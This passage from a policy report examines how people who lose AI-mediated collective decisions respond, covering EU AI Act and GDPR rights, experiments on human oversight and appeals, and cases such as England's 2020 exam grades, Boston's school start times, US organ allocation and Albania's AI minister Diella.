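The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). An amending law that entered into force a few days earlier (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems on the annex's list, these rules now start on 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).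 The right depends on that classification, so it may be difficult to enforce before then.

The amended law exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The right also leaves out most people who lose collective decisions. The list covers areas such as employment, education, migration, law enforcement and access to essential services. The rejected psychology student could probably use the right if a university relied on AI to refuse her, but a system that chooses a city's building projects doesn't obviously fit any of these areas. The article also excludes one category on the list, which the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* describes as safety components in road traffic, energy and water supply, and digital infrastructure. Other EU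 or national laws can create further exceptions.

Even if the list included budget systems, the district could not bring a claim as a group, because the article covers individual decisions. Each eastern resident would have to show that losing the crossing had significantly affected her personally. She could then ask what part the AI system had played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't expressly require the city to tell her which other projects it had considered or who had benefited.

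## Human oversight and the right to appeal

An explanation doesn't change the budget. The eastern residents can get their crossing only if someone has the power to change the result and a reason to reconsider it. A city could have a person approve the AI system's proposal, have a person hear from the people it affects, let those who lost appeal, or re-examine the decision after a set time. Any of these can become a formality, and people who judge the procedure from outside may not notice.

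### Approving the AI's proposal

Suppose the system sends its list of eleven projects to a council committee, which can accept the list, amend it or send it back. How much this protects the east depends on the committee's time, information and powers. A committee with two hours to check a list drawn from 300 proposals has 24 seconds per proposal. If it sees only the winners, it can't tell that the crossing lost narrowly. If it could only accept or reject the whole list, it would have to hold up all eleven projects to help the east.

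Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much human involvement people want in decisions about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees in municipalities. Depending on the version participants read, an official decided alone, an algorithm decided alone, or an official consulted an algorithm and either treated its assessment as extra information or relied on it in most cases. Participants rated the procedure fairest when the official treated the assessment as extra information, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They rated an official who decided alone about as fair as one who mostly followed the algorithm. Participants did not know how any case had turned out, so none of them were rating a procedure after losing under it.

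*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the human-AI fairness gap disappeared, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, however, the gap closed only partly. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar notice on an earlier version, describes a comparison of thorough and brief reviews in which the brief review closed the gap completely. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

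Two smaller experiments had conflicting results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants rated a legal decision made by a human and an AI system together about as fair as one made by a human. In *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026), 224 participants rated mixed decisions less fair than those made by a human alone or by AI alone. Explanations helped in every case but did not remove the difference. Merz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how benevolent the decision-maker seemed, and suggest that people feel uneasy when it is unclear who is deciding. The larger experiments deserve more weight, but they concern courts, where people are used to a judge having the last word.

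A city can test whether its committee catches errors by secretly including a few drafts with deliberate faults, such as a project counted twice, and seeing how many the committee finds. The city would learn less from fairness ratings, which don't show whether the committee is catching anything. The share of proposals that the committee changes is also a poor measure, because a good system needs few changes.

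### Siting wind turbines with AI or a citizens' council

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on a collective decision, where to build wind turbines. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 people in Germany took part. Some read that an AI system proposed sites using technical and geographical data and information on local acceptance and demographics. Others read that a citizens' council had preselected the sites. In both versions, officials at the regional authority had to approve the proposals.

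On a five-point scale, people rated the AI arrangement 0.23 points lower for input legitimacy, their sense of having a say. The arrangements did not differ detectably in how fair and appropriate the process seemed, or in whether people expected it to achieve its goals. There was also no detectable difference in how people viewed the decision itself, on Starke and Lünich's combined measure of acceptance, agreement and satisfaction. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, and the margin of error makes a difference much above 0.17 unlikely.

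Opinions about wind power mattered far more. Participants rated the decision 0.88 points higher for each extra point of support for wind power. Half the participants also read a statement from the economics minister that presented energy as a weapon in an economic conflict, but this did not make them more willing to accept a role for AI.

Lünich and colleagues warn that they did not isolate the effect of AI, because the citizens' council also gave people a much more visible way to take part. Few planning processes have such a council, so the AI arrangement might have done no worse than an ordinary planning office. Participants may also have barely noticed the difference, since they rated the role of technology at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI version and 3.2 in the other. None of them learned that a turbine would stand near their home, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people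 who would lose most.

### A hearing before an AI judge

At a hearing, the eastern residents could add what their written proposal left out, such as near misses outside the school that nobody had reported to the police. The hearing could change the decision only if the person listening had the power to correct a score, reopen the list or put the matter to a vote, and if the council had not yet signed the building contracts.

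In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether a hearing matters when no human is listening. Participants read about a man who always lost. Depending on the version, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing. In the algorithm's hearing, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm then evaluated his credibility and emotions. The reasoning either used a flowchart that anyone could follow and repeat or was too complex to describe simply.

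The table shows the effect of each change on procedural fairness, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Change | September 2020: 1,710 people, all three cases | March 2021: 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people could follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a hearing before an algorithm helped less than one before a human, although their estimates lean that way. A hearing before a human added 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, while one before an algorithm added 0.13 and 0.23. Across the two experiments combined, a hearing before an algorithm added about 0.17 points less. That difference is borderline statistically significant, so a hearing may still help more when the listener is human.

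In the bail experiment, participants rated an algorithm about as fair as a human when the algorithm held a hearing and reasoned clearly and the human did neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". Such an algorithm could appeal to officials in a city with too few staff to hear everyone, but the comparison favours the algorithm by holding the human to a lower standard.

The participants' doubts about the algorithm had little to do with being heard. The researchers estimate that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the fairness gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. As with arrow B in the Swedish model, nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so the percentages are rough. They also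 suggest a difficulty for budgets, because a court can try to show that its algorithm accurately predicts who will flee before trial, but no such record can show that a crossing deserved money more than a cycle path did.

### What an appeal gains

An appeal starts when someone on the losing side claims that something went wrong. It needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision and can reverse it. The appeal changes nothing if the reviewer just runs the same system on the same data, or if the deadline passes before residents can get the figures behind the decision.

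For *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys on perceived legitimacy over four months on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each survey had between 384 and 538 American respondents, who read 20 to 30 short descriptions of companies' automated decisions about adverts, music playlists, video removals, job applications and insurance claims. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, using a slider that ran from −100 to +100 with the numbers hidden.

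When the person in the description got a bad outcome, such as an unpaid insurance claim, the average rating was −4.07 if they could not appeal and 17.89 if they could appeal to a review board. For good outcomes the rating hardly changed, at 33.23 without an appeal and 35.83 with one. On these figures, being able to appeal halves the gap between good and bad outcomes by raising ratings of the bad ones.

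The 22-point gain is probably too high, however, because it compares different people in separate surveys. The estimated penalty for a bad outcome was 43.90 points in the survey that mentioned no safeguards. In the survey that mentioned them, the penalty was 27.43 points, averaged over every safeguard, including a bare notice that a computer had decided. Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable, so the next table shows how many points each safeguard added compared with that bare notice. An asterisk marks effects that chance is unlikely to explain.

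| Safeguard | No outcome given | Good or bad outcome | Outcome given, and some decisions based partly on race or the day of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5* | +8.3* | +1.7 |
| Yearly independent audit for bias | −3.0* | +3.0* | +2.2 |
| A professional oversees the system | −6.5* | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6* | −4.6* | −2.0 |

The right to appeal was the only safeguard that clearly helped whether or not people were given an outcome. Its effect of 8.3 points is about 0.04 of the scale, the same as the average effect of procedure in the Swedish experiments, although those experiments measured acceptance.

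An appeal did not make up for bad criteria. Respondents rated decisions based partly on race −34.09 on average without an appeal and −31.94 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when the person got a good outcome and could appeal, the rating for these decisions was −24.59, well below that for an ordinary bad outcome with no appeal. Respondents were a little more forgiving of decisions based partly on the day of the week, which they rated −21.87 without an appeal and −13.12 with one. Their reaction to race makes sense, because an appeal can fix one person's result while the same criterion goes on affecting everyone who doesn't appeal.

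Adding a professional overseer brought no improvement in these surveys, although a human reviewer closed the fairness gap in the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. This may be because the reviewer looked at the individual case and had the final say, while the company's professional only oversaw the automated system. If people want someone to be accountable for the decision in their own case, hiring a head of AI oversight would not satisfy them.

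### Why appeals suit errors better than priorities

In the earlier example, the western cycle path beat the crossing by 64 points to 56. Suppose the city had missed some votes for the crossing, and the crossing's popularity score should have been 65 instead of 50. Its total would then be 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 80, or 68, and it should have won. An appeal works well here because the reviewer can count the votes. But the two projects are competing for the same money, so the cyclists would lose if the error were corrected.

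Now suppose the count was right, and the eastern residents argue that need should make up 34 per cent of the score instead of 20. If the reviewer agrees, the cyclists can then appeal to restore the 20. No fact settles the matter, so the appeals could go back and forth indefinitely. The new weight would also apply to every other project, so a district that had no part in the dispute could lose money. An unelected panel that rules on such appeals is in effect setting the city's priorities.

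Appeals about individuals can have the same problem. If a parent wins an appeal for a place at a full daycare centre, another child may have to wait. But the authority can sometimes admit one more child, and reversing a wrong parole decision doesn't send anyone else to prison.

A city could hold back part of the money to correct errors found on appeal. If it kept 4 per cent of its €23 million until the deadline for appeals, it would have €920,000 to pay for projects that had lost through an error, and the winners would keep what they had been promised. The initial budget would be slightly smaller, and the reserve might not cover an expensive mistake. It also would not resolve disputes about weights, since every losing district could claim a share.

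### After the announcement

Losers may also want a say in what happens next, even if the result stands. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, in *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It isn't over until it's over"), identify four things that decision-makers can do after an unpopular decision:

- tell the people affected directly, instead of leaving it to the media
- explain which values the decision was meant to serve
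- let those affected influence how officials carry it out
- compensate them, for example by keeping a meeting place in a village that loses its school

The researchers ran two survey experiments in Sweden about the closure of an invented school, Alléskolan. In the first, 2,911 people imagined that the school was in their municipality, and half of them also imagined that a friend's child went there. In the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went there. Participants gave their first reaction to the closure and then read about how it had come about. The researchers varied the announcement, the explanation, the chance to influence what followed, and whether there had been a dialogue with parents beforehand. They then asked how much participants accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision-makers.

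People who imagined being directly affected were harder to win over, but all three steps helped. The explanation that helped described benefits, such as better teaching. Dialogue before the decision also made people more positive, but the later steps helped with or without it, so they may still be useful to a council that has skipped consultation. The researchers also recommend compensation, although they do not describe varying it. They stress that reading about an invented school is different from losing a real one.

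None of these steps lets anyone change the result. Parents could help organise the school bus, but the school would still close. For the eastern residents, the equivalent might be choosing where to put a temporary crossing guard. Such a choice is a formality if officials have already settled those details too. Voters may not forgive even a council that gives way completely. The University of Gothenburg's *Unpopular political proposals affect electoral outcomes even if not implemented* reports that leading parties in Swedish municipalities lost votes even in districts where they withdrew a plan to close a school.

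### Looking again after a set time

A scheduled re-evaluation uses evidence that didn't exist at the time of the decision. After two years, for example, the council could compare the number of cyclists on the new path with the forecast, and count injuries outside the eastern school. It could then fund the crossing, change the weights or stop using the system.

Such a review can easily become a formality. If the council sets no targets in advance, it can call almost any result a success. The officials who bought the system may also be the ones who judge it, using figures the system produces. The review also comes too late to recover money spent on construction, so it can do more to improve the rule that picks projects than the projects themselves.

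An expiry date is stricter than an ordinary review because the weights lapse unless the council votes to keep them. Under a review, they stay in force if the council does nothing. Neither helps the east if the western majority wins every vote, and the same is true of revising the system's objective.

The experiments above did not test re-evaluation or expiry. Researchers could test them by telling all participants that they had lost, and telling half of them that the council would have to renew the rule in two years.

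### Remedies for a whole district

The eastern residents lost as a group, so a remedy they can use together may suit them better than hundreds of separate appeals. Of the four remedies below, only the audit has been tested in any of the experiments in this section, and those experiments concerned companies' decisions about individuals.

| Remedy | What it could do for the east | Main weakness | Status |
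|---|---|---|---|
| Petition threshold | Force the council to reopen the weights | A high threshold shuts out small districts | Proposed |
| Independent audit | Check the data and whether the system treats districts alike | Auditors can find errors but can't say which priorities are right | Tested by Martin and Waldman, with small and mixed effects |
| Legislative override | Let elected councillors replace the system's list | A majority can use it against the east | Proposed |
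| Expiry date | End the current weights unless the council renews them | Comes too late for projects already built | Proposed |

The petition threshold determines who can use the petition. If the east has a fifth of the city's voters, a threshold of 10 per cent of all voters in the city would require half of eastern voters to sign. At 5 per cent, a quarter would be enough, but a district with only a tenth of the voters would still need half of its own. Requiring signatures from a quarter of the voters in any one district would treat large and small districts alike. What the petition triggers matters just as much, because a persistent minority will probably lose again in a citywide referendum. It would do better with a review of the weights or a guaranteed share of the reserve.

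If councillors can override the algorithm, losers have an elected person to hold responsible. But if the five districts had equal numbers of councillors who voted as blocs, any three could outvote the other two and take projects from them. Requiring four districts to agree would make that harder, but it would also make it harder for the east to win an override. The city could limit the damage by letting councillors add projects from the reserve but not remove any. The override would become a formality if councillors never dared to depart from the list, while the AI system would be little more than an adviser if they rewrote it every year.

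These remedies could also be used in sequence. An audit could first check whether the east lost because of an error, which an appeal can correct. If the audit found no error, the dispute would be about priorities, and a petition could take it to the council.

### What EU law requires

The main existing duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations that make such decisions must generally provide safeguards, including "at least the right to obtain human intervention" (quoted in Martin and Waldman) and the chance to express a view and contest the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that the article has several exceptions, so the right to a human decision may depend on the context.

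The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human review at the end, however brief, because the article may then seem not to apply. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made the article harder to avoid in this way. It ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

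Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A committee that spent 24 seconds on each proposal would struggle to meet that standard. These duties do not apply to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, because of the same postponement that affects the right to an explanation.

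The GDPR and the AI Act are unlikely to help the eastern residents much. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about an identifiable person, and a list of building projects does not obviously qualify. Nor is a budgeting system clearly on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. National law or the city's own rules would probably have to provide for any petition, audit, override or expiry date in the district.

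## Algorithmic allocations that losers fought or accepted

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people said they would do. Petitions, appeals and lawsuits are better evidence of whether losers go along with a decision, because they take time and sometimes money. But these cases are not a fair sample. England's 2020 exam grades and Boston's 2017 school timetable are famous because they failed, and an algorithm that people put up with rarely makes the news. The cases can help explain how losers defeat a decision, but not how often they try. The systems were also statistical rules and optimisation programs, much simpler than modern AI.

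### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) says the replacement was meant to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, asked schools for a grade for every student in each subject and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest.

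Schools were generous with A-level grades, which university places depend on. The grades they gave were about 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results, as Camden reported in *Ofqual predicts slightly better GCSE and A-level results*. Ofqual wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, so its model had to lower many of these grades.

For large classes, the model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, then assigned them in the order teachers had ranked the students. Suppose a school entered 20 students for chemistry. In previous years, 10 per cent of its chemistry students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D, and this year's students had done no better in their earlier exams. The model would award roughly two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teachers had awarded five As, the students they ranked third,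 fourth and fifth would drop to a B, however good their work was. The teachers' grades affected the result only through the ranking.

This method is unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades where a school had five or fewer students in a subject, and gave them some weight in slightly larger classes. Private schools had more of these small classes, so their students were more likely to keep generous grades.

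On results day, 13 August, 39 per cent of A-level grades in England, about 280,000 results, were lower than the ones schools had submitted. Most of these fell by one grade, but about 3.5 per cent of all results fell by two or more. Sixth-form colleges, which teach large classes, were among the worst affected. Some told their national association that two thirds of their results had gone down.

Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the model's adjustments were similar overall across social groups, although many people concluded that it had punished the poor. Compared with their teachers' grades, better-off students lost more at A and A*, and poorer students lost more at lower grades. These averages don't address the complaint about small classes, and they would have meant little to a strong student whose school had never had an A*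 in her subject.

Ofqual withheld the full details of its model from students until results day because it thought some people could otherwise work out results unfairly early. Students could then read a long technical report, but the reason for a lower grade was usually the record of earlier students at their school, which they could not have changed.

Students also had few ways to appeal. Under the official guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), they could not challenge their teachers' academic judgement in grading or ranking them, and only their school could bring an appeal about the model. Just before results day, the government promised that mock exam marks could also be grounds for an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

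By then students were protesting outside the Department for Education and lawyers were preparing court challenges. The Scottish government had set a precedent for them by abandoning a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August, four days after the results and before any court had ruled on the model, ministers and Ofqual conceded. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* records that students received the higher of the school's grade and the model's.

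Formal appeals are rare in an ordinary year. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* reports 2,170 challenged grades out of 6.7 million in 2024–25, although many more students first ask for a review of their marking. In 2020 an appeal could at best have corrected one school's results, but the protesters objected to the whole method.

The government could also give way easily because it already had a second set of grades and could raise one student's grade without lowering anyone else's. Universities had to deal with much of the disruption, as they suddenly had more qualified applicants than places.

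### Boston's school timetable in 2017

Boston's public school system wanted teenagers to sleep longer and held a competition for a better way to plan bus routes and school hours, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. One bus serves several schools each morning, so if high schools start later, other schools have to start earlier or the city needs more buses. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) explains that officials moved younger children's classes earlier to keep transport costs down.

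The School Committee approved the change unanimously in early December 2017, according to Metro's *Boston public schools will not implement new school start times*. Older pupils would benefit from starting later. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27 per cent to more than 94 per cent. But 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new hours, and some younger children would start at 7:15, WBUR (2017) reported. Jamaica Plain News named three schools in one neighbourhood that would open at least two hours earlier. They would also close earlier, so working parents would have to find and pay for afternoon care.

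Superintendent Tommy Chang defended the plan as fairer. According to his figures in GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), 10 per cent of white, 27 per cent of Latino and 31 per cent of Black elementary pupils started before 8 a.m. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start that early.

That is more equal but worse for every group. The share of Black children with an early start would have risen by nearly 20 percentage points and the share of white children by nearly 40. The same hours can also burden families unequally, since a parent on a fixed shift can't easily collect a child two hours earlier. Chang defended the plan on grounds of racial equity, but the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups objected that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour.

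The city had consulted students, families and staff. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports 17 community meetings and about 10,000 students, relatives and staff reached in all. But the meetings had not made clear how the plan would change each family's day, and families had no chance to try out the model. Parents who favoured later starts for teenagers had given their views without knowing that they would lose from the decision, and learned only in December that their own seven-year-old would have to start school earlier.

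Parents organised within days. By 11 December their online petition had more than 5,300 signatures, and they planned to collect more outside supermarkets, according to *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (adamg, 2017). Hundreds packed the committee's meeting two days later. One mother told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to a press report collected by QUEST, a parents' group. The city council's president, Michelle Wu, joined the opposition, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Chang first promised to rethink the plan, then dropped it on 22 December. He wrote to families that the new times had disrupted their schedules more than the city intended.

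The reversal also had losers. Most teenagers continued to start before 8 a.m., and Black and Latino children were still about three times as likely as white children to have an early start. Because these pupils had never had the better hours, their families were much harder to mobilise than families who stood to lose the hours they had.

Boston did use the same team's algorithm from the competition to plan bus routes for two years running, and in the summer of 2017 this cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. This suggests that parents objected mainly to the hours and would have disliked them whoever had set them.

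### School places in England

Every year, England's system for allocating school places disappoints thousands of families, yet it remains in use. Parents list schools in order of preference. Schools with too many applicants rank them by published criteria, such as whether a sibling already attends and how far away the child lives. The local council then combines the lists and gives each child a place at the highest school on their parents' list that can offer one.

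Economists call the standard procedure for this deferred acceptance, and it works as follows:

1. Each child applies to the first school on the parents' list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants who rank highest on its criteria, up to its number of places, and turns the rest away.
3. Children without a place apply to the next school on their list, where they can displace a child who ranks lower.
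4. This continues until nobody moves, and only then do the places become final.

If a child is refused a place at a school her parents preferred to the one she got, everyone admitted there ranked above her on that school's criteria. The council can give her parents a short reason that they can check, for example that the last child admitted lived 0.8 miles away and theirs lives 1.1 miles away. The rule has changed in response to complaints. Some schools used to favour parents who had put them first, so a child who missed a popular first choice was also at a disadvantage when considered for her lower choices. England banned the practice in 2007.

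Parents who are still unhappy can appeal to an independent panel. The Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2026) reports that panels heard 7,600 primary appeals in 2026, or 1.0 per cent of admissions, and upheld 15 per cent of them. They heard 27,100 secondary appeals, or 3.6 per cent of admissions. All three percentages were the lowest since 2016.

These rates are low partly because so many families get the school they want. In 2025, parents appealed 1.9 per cent of primary admissions. If one family in ten missed the school it wanted, that would mean nearly one loser in five appealed, so the low rates do not show that all losers accept the result. Many appeals also end early, with panels hearing only 8,999 of the 14,584 that primary parents lodged that year.

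The number of appeals also depends on the chance of success. The law limits infant classes to 30 pupils, so panels have little room to admit another child. The Department for Education's figures for 2025 allow a comparison with older primary classes:

| | Infant classes | Older primary classes |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions appealed | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Heard appeals that succeeded | 9.7% | 28.3% |

Parents of older children appealed more than three times as often as parents of infants, and were nearly three times as likely to win. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, many older children need a place because they have moved house. Some parents of infants probably knew they had little chance, so their lower appeal rate doesn't show that they minded losing less.

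Secondary school appeals are a more serious test. Panels heard 29,640 of them for 2024–25 and upheld 19.9 per cent, giving about 5,900 children a place that the original allocation had denied them (Forbes Solicitors, *Latest data shows drop in admission appeals*, 2025). Parents also complain about the panels. In March 2026 the department published advice on how panels should follow the appeals code, based on complaints about academies, which are state schools run independently of councils (*Academies admission appeals complaints review*). But these parents wanted a different result under the existing rules, while students in 2020 wanted the rules scrapped.

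### Donated organs in the United States

In the United States, a national network has matched donated organs to patients by computer since the 1980s. When an organ becomes available, a program ranks the compatible patients. The ranking factors vary by type of organ and include medical urgency, waiting time and distance. If a patient's doctors turn down the organ, the network offers it to someone further down the list.

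Patients who lost out under the US organ allocation system have repeatedly challenged its rules, and some have won. In June 2013 the parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, went to court over a rule that put children under 12 behind older patients for adult lungs. A federal judge ordered officials to stop applying the rule to her. Within days, the national transplant network let doctors ask a review board to treat other young children as if they were older. In November 2017 another lung patient sued because the network offered organs first within local areas, some of which had far more donors than others. That same month, the network replaced those areas with a circle around the donor's hospital.

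Changing the boundaries for livers led to a longer fight. In December 2018 the network approved a policy that would send more livers to very sick patients further from the donor. Hospitals and patients in parts of the South and Midwest expected to lose organs and sued the following spring. They won a delay, but a judge eventually refused to block the policy, and it took effect in February 2020. The hospitals kept using the system because they had no other source of livers.

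A mistake in the data led to one of the largest corrections. Many hospitals had used a formula that rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same test results, so Black patients often joined the waiting list later than they should have. The network banned the formula in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received an average of two years of extra waiting time. Hospitals identified the affected patients, so patients did not have to discover the error and appeal individually.

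The published rules have remained in place, but officials follow them less often. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that officials had skipped patients on the waiting list in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, far more often than a few years earlier. Patients usually don't know that they have been passed over, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that they consent.

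### Albania's AI minister

Albania is the one recent case of a government giving AI a formal public role. Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025, and later that year Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it to parliament as a minister who would help clean up how the state buys goods and services. Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

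More than a year later, Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. At a roundtable in June 2026, a procurement official said the state planned to use AI for tasks including bid evaluation and complaint handling (European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5*). On 17 November, Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing (Kalemi's 2026 *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). But Rama said at the presentation that the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic system, and his government promised that people would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

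If the state builds the system Rama describes, procurement will become an AI-mediated decision. Diella would collect information on each company from more than 40 public registers, help draft the specifications and assess the bids. Rama told procurement officials, in a speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, that a commission would then use that information to make the final choice. He has also promised that anyone with an objection will be able to have the whole process reviewed by hand (Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*). The value of that promise will depend on how often the commission disagrees with Diella.

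Diella has not chosen any winning bidders, so no bidder has lost to it, and the main legal challenge came from politicians. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. In October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request, largely because the case fell outside the court's powers of review. They held that the decrees created no new public powers and that Diella was not a constitutional office-holder whose appointment they could examine. They added that a technological tool can't create public powers or take them over (Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella*). The court's full reasons, published in November, describe Diella as having no legal personality and carrying out no public functions (24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”*,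 2026).

Researchers will at least have a baseline for Diella. Companies made 1,151 procurement complaints in 2024, up from 1,019 in 2023, and 42 of the 1,050 decisions the procurement commission issued in 2024 went to court (Euronews Albania's *EU Report*). If complaints fall once the AI system is running, the government will probably say that companies trust it.

In a criminal investigation, prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that none of the accused had been indicted and that Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. If the kidnapping allegation is true, it is an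 extreme example of how appeals can disappear even though the losers have not accepted the result.

### Why some allocations lasted

The table compares the cases on features that might explain why losers fought or gave in.

| | England's grades | Boston's timetable | English school places | US organs | Albanian tenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated?** | Once for each student | One change, meant to last | Yearly, but seldom for the same family | Constantly, often for the same patient | Constantly |
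| **Losers** | Nationwide, but grouped in schools | Grouped in schools | Mostly scattered | Scattered, unless a region loses | None from AI so far |
| **Earlier entitlement** | The teacher's grade | The existing hours | Usually none | Waiting time, local supply | None to a contract |
| **Reasons given** | A general model | Citywide aims | Criteria applied to the child | Published rules, but few details of each match | Promised |
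| **Appeal** | Narrow, through the school | Meetings and protest | Independent panel | Review boards and courts | Existing commission and courts |
| **Political backing** | Gone in four days | Gone in about two weeks | Steady | Mostly steady | Government for, opposition against |

The explanation that best fits these cases is that people fight a decision when it takes away something they already felt entitled to. Students could compare the model's grade with their teacher's, and Boston parents could compare the new 7:15 start with their child's existing start time. The liver dispute also fits, because it began when a rule change threatened a supply that some hospitals were used to. People may accept a rule for years and then fight hard when it changes, so some of the apparent consent to school matching and organ allocation may be habit.

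Losing together also mattered. English students got their results on the same morning, and Boston parents met at the school gate. By contrast, a family that misses a school place may know nobody else who missed the same one. The eastern residents of the invented city are neighbours and all learn about the budget at once, so they might also fight the decision. But they never had the crossing, so they have less to defend than the Boston parents did.

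The chance of winning next time is central to the theory of repeated losing, but it explains less here. A patient can wait for another organ, but most families get only one try at a secondary school and still go along with the result. The existence of an appeal doesn't fully distinguish the accepted allocations from the contested ones either, because England's grades formally had one. The school appeal panels differ in that parents can use them directly and sometimes win.

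The systems that lasted may have done so because nobody could easily give the losers what they wanted. Ministers could quickly raise 280,000 grades, and Boston could satisfy objectors by keeping its existing timetable, but no minister can as easily supply more kidneys or more places at a full school. Losers who see no alternative may comply without thinking the decision legitimate, and appeal records don't show which of the people who complied thought it was.

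With five cases and at least six features, many explanations would fit. None of the cases includes a human decision on the same question for comparison. England comes closest, since its students had one grade from a model and another from their teachers. But the teachers' grades were usually higher, so it is unclear whether the students preferred them because they trusted teachers more or just wanted the better grade.

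## When losers should not accept the outcome

Losers sometimes accept a decision for bad reasons. The eastern residents might accept the budget because they assume a machine is impartial, because an AI interviewer was kind to them, or because they can appeal to a panel that has never upheld an appeal. The city would then have their consent even if the crossing was rejected because of a counting error that nobody checked for.

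A resident who refuses to accept a decision can still obey it while she appeals, protests or campaigns to replace the system. How far she should go depends on what is wrong with the decision. A miscount justifies an appeal, but she may have no duty to obey a budget that nobody had the authority to set.

### Consent that an authority can manufacture

*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) warns about staged hearings and gives the example of an American injury case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients. One lawyer worried that his or her client, the plaintiff, would refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge dressed for a trial and let her tell her story from the witness chair in an otherwise empty courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement.

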